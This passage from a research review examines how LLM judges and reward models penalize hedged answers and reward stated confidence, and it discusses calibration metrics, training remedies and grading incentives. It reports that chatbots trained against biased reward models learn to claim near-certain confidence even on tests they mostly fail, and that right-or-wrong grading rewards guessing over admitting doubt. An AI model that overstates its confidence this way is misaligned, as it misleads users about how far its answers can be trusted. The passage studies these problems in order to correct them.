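The writer could also hedge the inference by saying "This suggests that the city should lower the limit," which leaves both premises unchanged but presents them as partial support for the conclusion.

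A judge of soundness should compare the strength of each claim with the evidence. If the city only counted injuries on Mill Road before and after the change, the hedged premise is more accurate and deserves a higher score. If it also compared Mill Road with many similar roads, the neutral premise may be justified. A judge of persuasiveness should instead predict how readers will respond. An overconfident premise could lower the soundness score and raise the persuasiveness score. A single rating for "quality" mixes the two, so a lower score for the hedged text could reflect either one.

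### What a direct test would need

A direct test could start with the debate speeches from Sternlicht and colleagues, or with shorter arguments on both sides of each topic, so that a judge's agreement with one side doesn't distort the average. A person should insert one hedge at a time into a premise, an inference or a conclusion. Asking a model to rewrite the whole text is riskier. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) found that models asked to improve arguments shortened them and merged sentences, while measures of persuasion and coherence rose.

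Each argument also needs a version with a certainty phrase and one with a filler phrase of similar length that expresses neither doubt nor confidence, such as "in this case". Comparing the hedged and filler versions would show whether judges lower scores because of the doubt or just because of the extra words. The results from automatic edits to research papers make this control particularly important.

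The hedges should vary in strength. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) lists hedges along with a group of models' estimates of how confident each one sounds. Researchers could check the finished texts with the prompt in *MetaFaith* (2025), which has a model rate a statement's assertiveness from 0 to 1. That prompt gives the highest rating to a statement that avoids the question, so a person would also need to confirm that each text still makes its original claims.

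The strength of the evidence should vary too. For Mill Road, the weak version would report a simple before-and-after count, and the strong version would add the comparison with similar roads. For each level of evidence, the effect of the hedge on the soundness score is

D = score with hedge − score without hedge.

Here are invented scores from two judges:

| Judge | Evidence | Without hedge | With hedge | D |
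|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weak | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| A | Strong | 4.2 | 3.9 | −0.3 |
| B | Weak | 3.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| B | Strong | 4.2 | 3.9 | −0.3 |

A test with only strong evidence would not distinguish the two judges, because both take off 0.3 points for the hedge. With weak evidence, judge A adds 0.4 points for the hedge, while judge B still takes off 0.3. Subtracting the D for strong evidence from the D for weak evidence measures how well a judge's scoring of the hedge fits the evidence. The difference is 0.7 for judge A and 0 for judge B.

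The judge should score soundness and persuasiveness in separate runs, so that one score can't influence the other. Its persuasiveness scores should be compared with changes in the opinions people report before and after reading the argument. Each person should read only one version, because someone who sees more than one may guess the purpose of the test.

The number of arguments required to detect a hedge's effect depends on how noisy the judge is. An 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.1 points on a ten-point scale requires about 400 arguments if the judge is as steady as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on research papers, and about 2,400 if it is as noisy as Gemini 3.5 Flash. These figures assume that each version gets one score and that the hedge has the same effect on every argument. Averaging several scores per version would lower them, and effects that vary between arguments would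 raise them.

Researchers should also analyse the exact scores instead of counting only large changes. *Jagged Judges* counts a change only if the score moves by at least two points on a five-point scale, which helps exclude minor drift. But in the reviews of research papers, the confident and hedged scores differed by at most one point on a ten-point scale in 85% of pairs, so a two-point threshold would have hidden most of that effect.

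## How do explicit probabilities affect the score, and where does the preference come from?

In tests from 2024, reward models gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence than to otherwise identical responses that stated low confidence. This preference can carry over to chatbots trained with these models, and one small chatbot learned to claim almost full confidence in nearly every answer. It is less clear where the preference comes from. In human preference data, hedged texts are chosen slightly less often, but the difference seems too small to explain how heavily one reward model penalized hedges.

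### What a number adds

"Probably" and "I am 70% sure" both express doubt, but only the second commits the speaker to a particular success rate. A single answer can't show whether the 70% was justified. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group b by its number of answers:

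ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 60 answers and gets 45 of them right (75%), then states 60% confidence in another 40 and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and 0. Weighting each gap by its share of the 100 answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

Training can also reward honesty directly when the model states a probability. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the reward v − (p − v)², where p is the stated probability and v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time earns an average of 0.49 if it states 70%, 0.40 if it states 100%, and 0.45 if it states 50%.

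Phrases can be checked against accuracy only loosely. In the multiple-choice test that supplied EMBER's hedges, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that 53% of answers with a certainty phrase were correct, compared with 32% of hedged ones. 53% is clearly too low for "I am certain", but "I'm not sure" doesn't imply any particular rate, so we can't say whether 32% is too high or too low.

The EMBER study, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, left out numerical probabilities because earlier research had found that people struggle to interpret them. That reason may not apply to model judges.

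### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models with RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added an instruction to rate one's confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the responses. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. They ran four comparisons:

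| Comparison | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Chosen, no score | Rejected, no score |
| Reversed | Chosen, low score | Rejected, high score |
| Same chosen response | High score | Low score |
| Same rejected response | High score | Low score |

The main results cover ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an ordinary reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chatbot trained on preference data with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model, but researchers can still calculate an implicit reward for a response by comparing the chatbot's probability of writing it with an earlier version's.

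Both models usually favoured the chosen response in the original comparison. In the reversed one, they favoured the rejected response much more often. When the two responses were identical, both models clearly preferred the higher score, even on rejected responses. The other reward models in the study had the same preference to varying degrees. The study shows the win counts only in bar charts, and they don't measure how much the rewards differed.

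The comparisons of identical responses are better controlled than most tests of hedges, because only the number changes and the grammar stays the same. But they never compare a response with a confidence score to the same response without one, so they can't separate a reward for high confidence from a penalty for low confidence. They also leave out the middle of the scale. "I am 70% sure" would count as high confidence here, and the test can't show whether a reward model treats it differently from "I am 100% sure".

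A preference for high confidence is reasonable when the response is good, so the comparisons of rejected responses matter most. But a rejected response can still be good, because "rejected" means only that another response was better. One rejected response in the study gives sensible advice on how to clean and wax a car. Under the instruction, the score expresses confidence in the response's "accuracy or helpfulness", so an 8 would suit this response better than a 2.

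When the researchers repeated the test without the instruction that explained the scale, the preference for high scores remained but was weaker. This suggests that the reward models were responding at least partly to the number as a confidence rating, because a simple preference for larger numbers should not depend on the instruction.

The experiment tested reward models from 2024 or earlier, not general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. The reward models in JudgeBiasBench differed widely in their sensitivity to assertive wording, so newer reward models may also differ in how they treat numbers.

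### Two ways to change the training

Leng and colleagues then tried to remove the preference. In the standard procedure, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a chatbot writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Their two methods each change a different part of this process, and neither requires known correct answers.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model:

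1. Collect pairs of chosen and rejected responses from 12 public datasets. Where the dataset includes quality scores, keep only pairs with a large gap. This removes, for example, pairs of maths solutions that reach the same answer.
2. Make a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of each response.
3. Train the reward model to prefer high confidence on the chosen response and low confidence on the rejected one.
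4. Use the retrained reward model to train the chatbot.

For a reward model R, step 3 minimizes the average of

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)),

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. The loss shrinks as each difference grows in the intended direction. After this training, the reward models favoured low confidence on rejected responses.

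The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores:

1. Ask the chatbot for an answer and a confidence score, and rescale the score to a number s between 0 and 1.
2. Remove the confidence score and have the reward model score the answer alone, which gives r.
3. Compare r with a running average of past rewards, A.
4. Add 2 × (r − A) × (s − 0.5) to r.

(This is the version behind the main results, according to the appendix. The formula in the paper's main text is a variant.)

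Suppose the running average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 ends up with 1.9 if the chatbot states a confidence of 9 out of 10, and 1.2 if it states 2. An answer that scores 0.5 ends up with 0.1 if the stated confidence is 9, and 0.8 if it is 2. High confidence therefore raises the score only for answers that were already above average.

Both methods use the reward model's or the annotators' preferences as a stand-in for correctness. If annotators preferred a persuasive wrong answer, PPO-M would train the reward model to favor high confidence in that answer.

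### From the reward model to the chatbot

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B answering CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, without written reasoning. Average confidence is calculated here as accuracy plus ECE, which is exact only if the chatbot was overconfident at every confidence level.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Average confidence (approx.) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 20.8 | 93% | 0.59 |
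| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 94% | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 22.2 | 100% | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 | 89% | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 | 82% | 0.58 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means stated confidence gives no information about which answers are correct.

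In the third row, which is the most informative, the researchers asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts but kept the original reward model, so a preference for high scores could influence the training. The chatbot learned to state nearly full confidence almost every time. By the same calculation, its average was about 99% or higher on all six test sets, including a maths test on which it got only 10% of the answers right. PPO-M used the same training prompts with the retrained reward model, and the average was lower on every test set, so the difference must come largely from the reward model. Mistral-7B, the other chatbot in the study, was already very confident after ordinary PPO, and adding the confidence requests raised its average by less than 2 points on every test set.

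The evidence that ordinary PPO makes chatbots overconfident is weaker. Leng and colleagues conclude that PPO worsens calibration, but for Llama-3-8B the expected calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, probably because accuracy rose while stated confidence stayed near the top of the scale. They also compared two public chatbots with their versions before preference training, and the trained versions did state high confidence more often.

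The remedies mostly lowered the models' stated confidence without making it more informative. On CommonsenseQA, neither produced a higher AUC than the chatbot had before PPO. On the maths test, Llama-3-8B trained with PPO-C was right 10% of the time, but its average confidence was still about 91%. A DPO version of PPO-M did better, cutting Mistral-7B's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 17.7 to 5.1 points and raising its AUC from 0.57 to 0.62.

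More recent work also finds that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced the internal components that produce a model's confidence score and found that they depended on which answer the model had chosen, but hardly on whether it was correct. A judge that took these scores at face value would have a poor guide to correctness.

### What human preference data contain

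To find out where confident language comes from, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined four preference datasets, including OpenAI's comparisons of web-based answers and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data. They counted hedges and certainty phrases in the chosen and rejected texts:

| | In chosen texts | In rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Certainty phrases | 2.72% | 2.95% |

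Certainty phrases were slightly more common in rejected texts, although the researchers had expected annotators to favour them. In direct comparisons, plain texts won 9% more often than texts with certainty phrases. Hedged texts won 8% less often than texts with certainty phrases and 9% less often than plain texts. The researchers conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

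The tilt is small. Every pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so the table implies that 47% of the texts with a hedge were chosen, as were 48% of those with a certainty phrase. Without any tilt, both figures would be 50%.

The data also can't show that the hedges caused the rejections, because the hedged texts may have been wrong or vague more often. One of the four datasets is synthetic, as its name indicates, so some of its preferences may not come from people.

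Zhou, Hwang and colleagues also tested an OpenAssistant reward model trained on these datasets. They used it to score replies to questions about capital cities, varying the opening with phrases such as "I think it's". Replies with plain openings had an average reward of 4.03, those with certainty phrases 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. EMBER's judges favored the three types in the same order when choosing between two outputs.

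The reward model's penalty for hedging is far larger than the preference against hedging in its training data. If the model was trained with the usual loss, the σ formula above converts a difference in reward into the predicted probability that people prefer one reply to another. The gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings gives a probability of more than 99% that people prefer the plain one, and the gap of 2.68 between certainty phrases and hedges gives 94% for the certainty phrase. The reward model may have exaggerated a weak pattern in the data. The short replies may also explain much of the gap, since a hedge makes up most of an opening like "I'm not sure, maybe it's" but only a small part of a typical chat response.

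### How the preference could reach a judge

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters reward confident answers, that reward models learn this preference, and that chatbots then learn to sound confident. To explain the bias of a prompted judge, the account needs one more step, from a chatbot that writes confidently to a judge that prefers confident texts by others. The evidence for each step differs:

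| Step | What researchers measured | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators prefer unhedged texts | Hedges are slightly more common in rejected texts | Whether the hedges caused the rejections |
| The reward model learns this from them | Reward models penalize hedges and low confidence scores | Whether the annotators' choices are the cause |
| The chatbot learns it from the reward model | Changing the reward model changed the chatbot's stated confidence | Whether the same happens with phrases |
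| The chatbot applies it as a judge | Neither study tested this | Whether writing confidently leads a model to prefer confident texts |

The first step needs a correction, because the preference data show no preference for certainty phrases. The third step has the best support, from the comparison of confidence requests with PPO-M. For phrases, the only evidence is a comparison of models at different stages of training. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more hedges than certainty phrases before preference training and the reverse afterwards, but the models may also have differed in other ways.

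The last step doesn't apply to reward models, which are already judges. For prompted judges, researchers could test it by having a model grade the same hedged answers before and after preference training. If the penalty appeared only afterward, preference training would be the likely cause.

Human raters may not be the only source of overconfidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports overconfidence in models trained with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check of the answer replaces human preferences. The study measures the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, not the confidence it states in words or numbers. This overconfidence does not necessarily make a model favour confident texts when it judges.

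### Why EMBER's human graders behaved differently

The penalty may still come from human preferences, even though hedges had almost no effect on the human graders in the EMBER study. Those graders were checking answers against a key, whereas preference annotators choose the response they think is better, often without a key.

People who don't know the answer rely on wording. In the experiment with capital cities, participants relied on plain statements and on certainty phrases nearly 90% of the time, far more often than on hedged replies. In a later version, participants saw whether each reply was correct, and hedges appeared only on wrong ones. After about 20 rounds, they relied on hedged replies about 1% of the time.

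An annotator without an answer key could learn the same habit from ordinary chatbot answers. Answers with certainty phrases were correct 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, so an annotator who preferred the certain answer would often pick the correct one. The slight tilt in the preference data could therefore come from people treating hedges as a sign that an answer is wrong, even if they don't dislike doubt itself.

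## When is it a mistake to score a hedged answer lower?

Scoring a hedged answer lower is almost always a mistake when the task is to check whether the answer is correct and the judge has the answer key. It is easier to defend when the judge has no key, or when the score should reflect how useful the answer is to a reader. But ranking a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one is very hard to justify, and some judges do it often.

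### The two positions

The first position is that a marker has no bearing on correctness, so a judge makes an error if adding one changes its verdict. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* states this most clearly. It describes markers as expressing uncertainty without affecting whether the text is true, and concludes that adding them should not change an ideal judge's accuracy.

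The other position is that a hedge or certainty phrase is information about how reliable or useful an answer is. Suppose a driver asks two strangers for directions. One says "left" and the other says "right, I think". Turning left is sensible, because people who hedge tend to know less. A judge that can't check an answer is in the same position as the driver.

The two positions mostly differ in what they assume about the task. The first assumes that the judge can check the content and must report only whether it is right, while the second assumes that the judge has to guess or is scoring something besides correctness.

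### What a hedge is worth to a judge with an answer key

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's unhedged answers are correct, but only 60% of its hedged ones are. If a judge has only these rates to go on, and its score is meant to estimate the chance that an answer is correct, it should score unhedged answers at 80% and hedged ones at 60%.

Now suppose the judge also compares each answer with a key. The comparison isn't perfect, because people can phrase a right answer in unexpected ways, so 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is correct once it has passed is:

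- unhedged: (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05) = 98.7%
- hedged: (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05) = 96.6%

| What the judge knows | Unhedged | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the answer has a hedge | 80% | 60% |
| The answer also passes the check | 98.7% | 96.6% |
| The answer also fails the check | 17.4% | 7.3% |

For answers that pass, the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 2. A judge that accepts any answer more likely right than wrong would give the same verdict in every row, with or without the hedge. The hedge would change the verdict only under an unusually strict standard, such as accepting no answer less than 97% likely to be right.

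By the same rule, a judge should reject a hedged answer that matches the key only if fewer than 5% of hedged answers are correct. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.95/0.05, or 19, so its probability of being correct stays below 50% only if the starting odds were worse than 1 to 19.

Real judges check less accurately than this. In EMBER, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct neutral answers and 17.9% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only about 5, and the limit becomes about 16%. Even in the difficult multiple-choice test by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 32% of hedged answers were correct. GPT-4o's 19-point penalty for correct hedged answers is therefore much too large for this reasoning to justify, except where a hedge had changed the claim itself. The calculation assumes that the check works equally well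 on hedged and unhedged answers.

A judge without an answer key can have a good reason to consider hedging. Suppose it relies on its own knowledge and passes 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. An answer that fails this check has a 63% chance of being correct if it is unhedged, but only 39% if it is hedged, so the judge should accept the unhedged answer and reject the hedged one.

In EMBER, though, the hedges carried no information about whether an answer was correct, because the researchers had added them to right and wrong answers alike. Treating hedges as evidence of error may help a judge score ordinary chatbot answers, but it could not help here.

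### Do models' hedges carry information?

The 80% and 60% in the example are invented, and the real figures depend on the model and the subject. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured them for seven models on seven datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. They had each model include a marker in its answers, then calculated the accuracy of the answers containing each marker, which they call "marker confidence". For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 20 were correct, so the phrase has a marker confidence of 64.5% there.

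This definition ignores what the phrase means to people. If a model were right 90% of the time when it wrote "perhaps", then "perhaps" would count as 90%. A judge could still use such a marker if the figure stayed the same across sets of questions.

To test this, the researchers calculated marker confidence on one part of a dataset and compared it with the model's accuracy on new questions. The average calibration error was 8.2 points on questions from the same dataset and 17.7 points on questions from other datasets. When the models stated their confidence as a number instead, the error was 16.6 points. Markers therefore did better than numbers on familiar material and slightly worse elsewhere. (The paper says that markers always beat numbers within a dataset, but its own table has an exception. For GPT-4o, the error was 8.6 points with markers and 7.6 with numbers.)

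Calibration error can be small even when the markers don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model were right 70% of the time whatever phrase it used, every marker would have a confidence of 70% and the error would be close to zero, but a judge could learn nothing from a hedge. The spread in confidence between markers is more relevant. Among markers used at least 100 times, its standard deviation averaged about 12% of the mean, or roughly 9 points for a model that is right 70% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 5 points for a marker used exactly 100 times, so some of the spread is probably real, but it is modest.

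The order of the markers also varied between datasets. If the order were stable, a marker like "probably" that ranked above "seems" on medical questions would also rank above it on legal ones. Liu and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.21 between datasets, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relationship. The average was still 0.21 when they included only markers used at least 100 times, so rare phrases don't explain the instability. With that restriction, the correlation was 0.39 for GPT-4o and −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B.

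Marker confidence followed the model's overall accuracy on each dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. A hedged answer to an easy question may therefore be more likely to be correct than a confident answer to a hard one. A fixed deduction for hedging is too crude, because a judge would need to take into account which model wrote the answer and how accurate that model is on the subject.

Very unreliable markers were rare. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a marker that was used at least 10 times and had a confidence below 10%. This is partly because most of the datasets are yes-or-no or multiple-choice tests, on which guessing alone gets more than 10% right. Still, the rarity of such markers gives a judge little reason to reject hedged answers that match the key.

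The gap in accuracy between certainty phrases and hedges in that multiple-choice test suggests that broad groups of markers may be more informative than single phrases. But a confidently worded answer can still be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models give wrong answers when they reproduce common human misconceptions, as well as when they guess. A model that has learned a misconception may repeat it without hedging.

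### Correctness, usefulness and fit

A rubric can reward at least three different things, and each implies its own ranking of hedged and confident answers:

| What the score measures | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Confident correct and hedged correct (equal); confident wrong and hedged wrong (equal) |
| Usefulness to a reader | Confident correct; hedged correct; hedged wrong; confident wrong |
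| Fit between stated confidence and accuracy | Confident correct; the two hedged answers, in an order that depends on the hedge; confident wrong |

Scoring a hedged answer lower is a mistake when the score is meant to measure only whether the content is correct, as it usually is on a benchmark with an answer key. Even if a model's hedged answers are wrong more often, the judge already penalizes the wrong ones, so an extra deduction for hedging counts the same mistakes twice.

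An answer's usefulness depends on what the reader does with it. Suppose acting on a correct answer earns 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses 3, and checking an answer takes away 0.2. A reader who trusts confident answers and checks hedged ones gets 1 point from a confident correct answer and 0.8 from a hedged correct one. This reader loses 3 points on a confident wrong answer, but only 0.2 on a hedged wrong one if the check reveals the error but not the right answer. If the reader ignores hedged answers, they are worth 0 whether correct or wrong. This is a realistic possibility, since few participants in the experiment with capital cities relied on strongly hedged replies. A judge of usefulness may therefore deduct points for hedging a correct answer, but it should deduct many more for stating a wrong answer confidently.

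Fit is the hardest of the three to score. One method uses the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 or 0), like the training reward for honest probabilities described earlier. These are the gaps if a confident answer means 95%:

| Answer | Hedge means 60% | Hedge means 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Confident correct | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hedged correct | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Hedged wrong | 0.36 | 0.09 |
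| Confident wrong | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A hedge fits a correct answer better than a wrong one if it means "more likely than not", and the reverse if it means "probably not". The judge therefore has to assign a probability to "I'm not sure" before it can rank the two hedged answers, and readers may disagree about that probability.

Matching confidence to accuracy can't replace correctness either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model that is always wrong but states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. If it stated the same confidence but was always right, its calibration error would be the highest possible.

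All three rankings put a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one, unless the hedge is so strong that it amounts to a denial. In EMBER's pairwise test, all five judges chose the wrong output more often when it was confident and the correct one was hedged than when both were neutral. Llama-3-8B chose the wrong output almost half the time when it was the confident one. The additional wrong choices are errors under all three rankings, although a judge that couldn't tell which output was correct may have had good reason to guess the confident one.

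In PolyJudge-Uncertain, GPT-4o-mini almost always preferred the assertive version when both answers were correct. This was a mistake if the judge was supposed to compare only correctness, since it should have declared a tie, but the choice is defensible if it was supposed to pick the answer that would help a reader more.

Arguments complicate the ranking further, because a hedged premise may be exactly what the evidence supports.

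### Does right-or-wrong grading discourage doubt?

Kalai, Nachum and their colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that the most common way of grading gives models no reason to admit doubt. If a correct answer gets 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, which beats "I don't know" whenever p is above 0. A blind guess at someone's birthday, for example, scores about 1/365 of a point on average. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits what it doesn't know, and developers who select models by their scores will favour the one that guesses.

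Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a model judge scores replies to real chats from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a reply with invented facts. This conclusion rests on the rubric's wording, not on a test of how judges apply it.

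Their proposal is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. If the model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns 0. The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75% the deduction is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

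A follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested whether accuracy scores work against caution. The study gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the cautious condition, each model answered twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% (calculated from the published scores), but also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that removed about two thirds of Gemini's errors. With 1 point deducted per wrong answer, the cautious method raised all four models' scores.

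The result shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it shapes the models that companies release. One of the paper's examples suggests that it isn't decisive. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question in the same set and got more than three quarters wrong. The later GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, and OpenAI released it even though its accuracy was slightly lower.

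Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that declines at the right times when a test states its point deductions may not do so in ordinary conversation.

### Declining is not the same as hedging

The argument about right-or-wrong grading applies directly to declining to answer, but only partly to hedging. "I don't know" contains no answer, so a judge with an answer key has nothing to mark correct. "I'm not sure, but the capital of Australia is Canberra" contains the right answer, so a judge that follows the key should give it full marks. The 2025 paper says that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit to answers that express uncertainty, which is too broad if it includes such hedged answers.

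With a perfect judge, then, right-or-wrong grading punishes a model for declining and is indifferent to hedging. The model gains nothing from the hedge, but it loses nothing either. A judge with a hedging penalty changes that. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right, and GPT-4o grades it with the acceptance rates it had for GPT-4's answers in EMBER:

| Response | Average score, perfect judge | Average score, GPT-4o as judge |
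|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Hedged answer | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

(The plain answer scores above 0.60 with GPT-4o because this judge also accepts some wrong answers. The table assumes that it never accepts "I don't know".)

The scoring rule pushes the model to answer when it should decline, and the judge's bias pushes the model to leave out the warning that its answer may be wrong. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. Deducting points for wrong answers would make declining worthwhile, but a biased judge would still reject correct hedged answers and might now deduct points for them.

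The proposed deductions also don't settle how to score a hedged wrong answer. Under the 75% rule, "I'm not sure, but it's Sydney" would lose 3 points, the same as "It's definitely Sydney", although the first is less likely to mislead a reader. Counting every hedged answer as "I don't know" would avoid that, but "I'm not sure, but it's Canberra" would then get no points. Both papers describe sorting responses into correct, wrong and "I don't know" as a simplification, and the 2026 paper leaves phrases such as "I would guess" to later work.

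## Can rubric wording, instructions or training reduce the effect?

Changing the judge's prompt can reduce the hedging penalty in one grading format and increase it in another. Asking one judge to reason step by step more than halved its hedging penalty in pairwise comparison but more than quadrupled it in single grading. Training cut one judge's bias sensitivity rate, averaged over twelve biases, from 26.9% to 10.8%, but the judge may have learned to mark confident answers down instead of ignoring confidence.

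### A warning and step-by-step reasoning

An appendix to *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, the EMBER study, tests two changes to the prompt. One adds the warning "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving." The other has the judge write out its reasoning, which the normal prompt forbids. The researchers tried both on Llama-3-70B, with these results:

| | Normal prompt | With warning | With reasoning |
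|---|---|---|---|
| **Single grading, correct answers by GPT-4** | | | |
| Accepted in neutral form | 94.8% | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Accepted with a hedge | 91.8% | 89.3% | 80.0% |
| Change (points) | −3.0 | −4.3 | −13.6 |
| **Pairwise comparison** | | | |
| Chose the correct output, both neutral | 88.5% | 88.3% | 94.8% |
| Chose the correct output, only that output hedged | 72.0% | 74.1% | 87.1% |
| Change (points) | −16.5 | −14.2 | −7.7 |

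The researchers conclude that both changes make the judge more robust, though neither fully solves the problem. This conclusion fits the pairwise results but not the single-grading results, where the penalty for hedging grew with both changes.

The warning did little in either format. It changed the penalty for correct answers by 1.3 points, or about 11 of 844 answers, which could easily be chance. The 2.3-point improvement in pairwise comparison is also weak evidence that the warning helps.

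The warning's vague wording may be part of the problem. A judge told that markers "may be deceiving" could ignore them, or it could become more likely to reject any answer that contains one. The warning may even have made the judge more likely to reject answers in general. With it, Llama-3-70B rejected 75.6% of the wrong neutral answers, up from 67.9%, although those answers had no added markers.

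The effect of reasoning is much too large to be due to chance. In single grading, hedges led the reasoning judge to reject about 123 correct answers it had accepted in neutral form, and to accept about 8 it had rejected. With the normal prompt, the counts were about 30 and 5. If a developer had used this judge to grade GPT-4's 1,000 answers, hedging all of them would have lowered GPT-4's score by about 4 points with the normal prompt and about 12 with reasoning.

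Reasoning did help with the most harmful kind of pair, in which the correct output is hedged and the wrong one is confident. Llama-3-70B chose correctly in 75.8% of these pairs with the normal prompt, 78.9% with the warning and 90.5% with reasoning.

### Why reasoning might help in one format and hurt in the other

In pairwise comparison the judge had no answer key, so it had to work out which output was right. Reasoning helps with this on tasks such as finding the first prime after 50. With reasoning, Llama-3-70B's error rate on neutral pairs fell from 11.5% to 5.2%, and its loss from hedging fell in almost the same proportion, from 16.5 to 7.7 points. This suggests that reasoning reduced how often the judge was unsure, but not how easily hedges swayed it when it was.

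In single grading, the judge had the answer key and only needed to check whether the answer matched it. Reasoning couldn't add much knowledge, and the judge accepted slightly fewer correct neutral answers with reasoning than without it. Reasoning did, however, leave more room for the hedge to affect the grade. A judge that must reply "Yes" or "No" immediately may just check for the right name, while one that writes a paragraph first may treat the question as unanswered because the answer begins with "I cannot provide a definitive answer".

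Some of those rejections could be right, because three of the EMBER phrases can withhold or deny the answer. Rejecting every answer that contains one of them would cause a drop of about 20 points, more than the 13.6-point drop here. Reasoning may therefore have made the judge better at noticing badly reworded answers. Reading the judge's explanations for the 123 rejected answers would show how often this happened.

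With reasoning, the judge also became stricter overall, rejecting 78.2% of wrong neutral answers, compared with 67.9% under the normal prompt. A stricter judge may require an answer to be both right and clearly asserted.

All of these results come from one 2024 model. The researchers did not test either prompt on GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B. Hedging hurt those two judges most in single grading, so they had the most room to improve.

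### Telling the judge not to penalize hedging

Kharchenko and colleagues tried three remedies, including two changes to the prompt, on the judges that had rated hedged interview answers lower. They gave these judges more explicit instructions.

One prompt instructs the judge to check whether hedging influenced a low rating. It also states that equally strong answers should get the same rating, and that hedging may show awareness of complexity rather than a lack of understanding. The other prompt gives three pairs of direct and hedged answers that deserve equal ratings, then instructs the judge to explain its scoring.

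The researchers report that the remedies reduced the score gap between hedged and confident answers across all the judges, but also that some judges stayed as biased or became more so. Both can be true if a judge improved with one remedy and got worse with another. The researchers suspect differences in the models' design and training affect whether a remedy works.

A smaller gap would not necessarily mean fairer scoring, because the example pairs don't all make the same claim:

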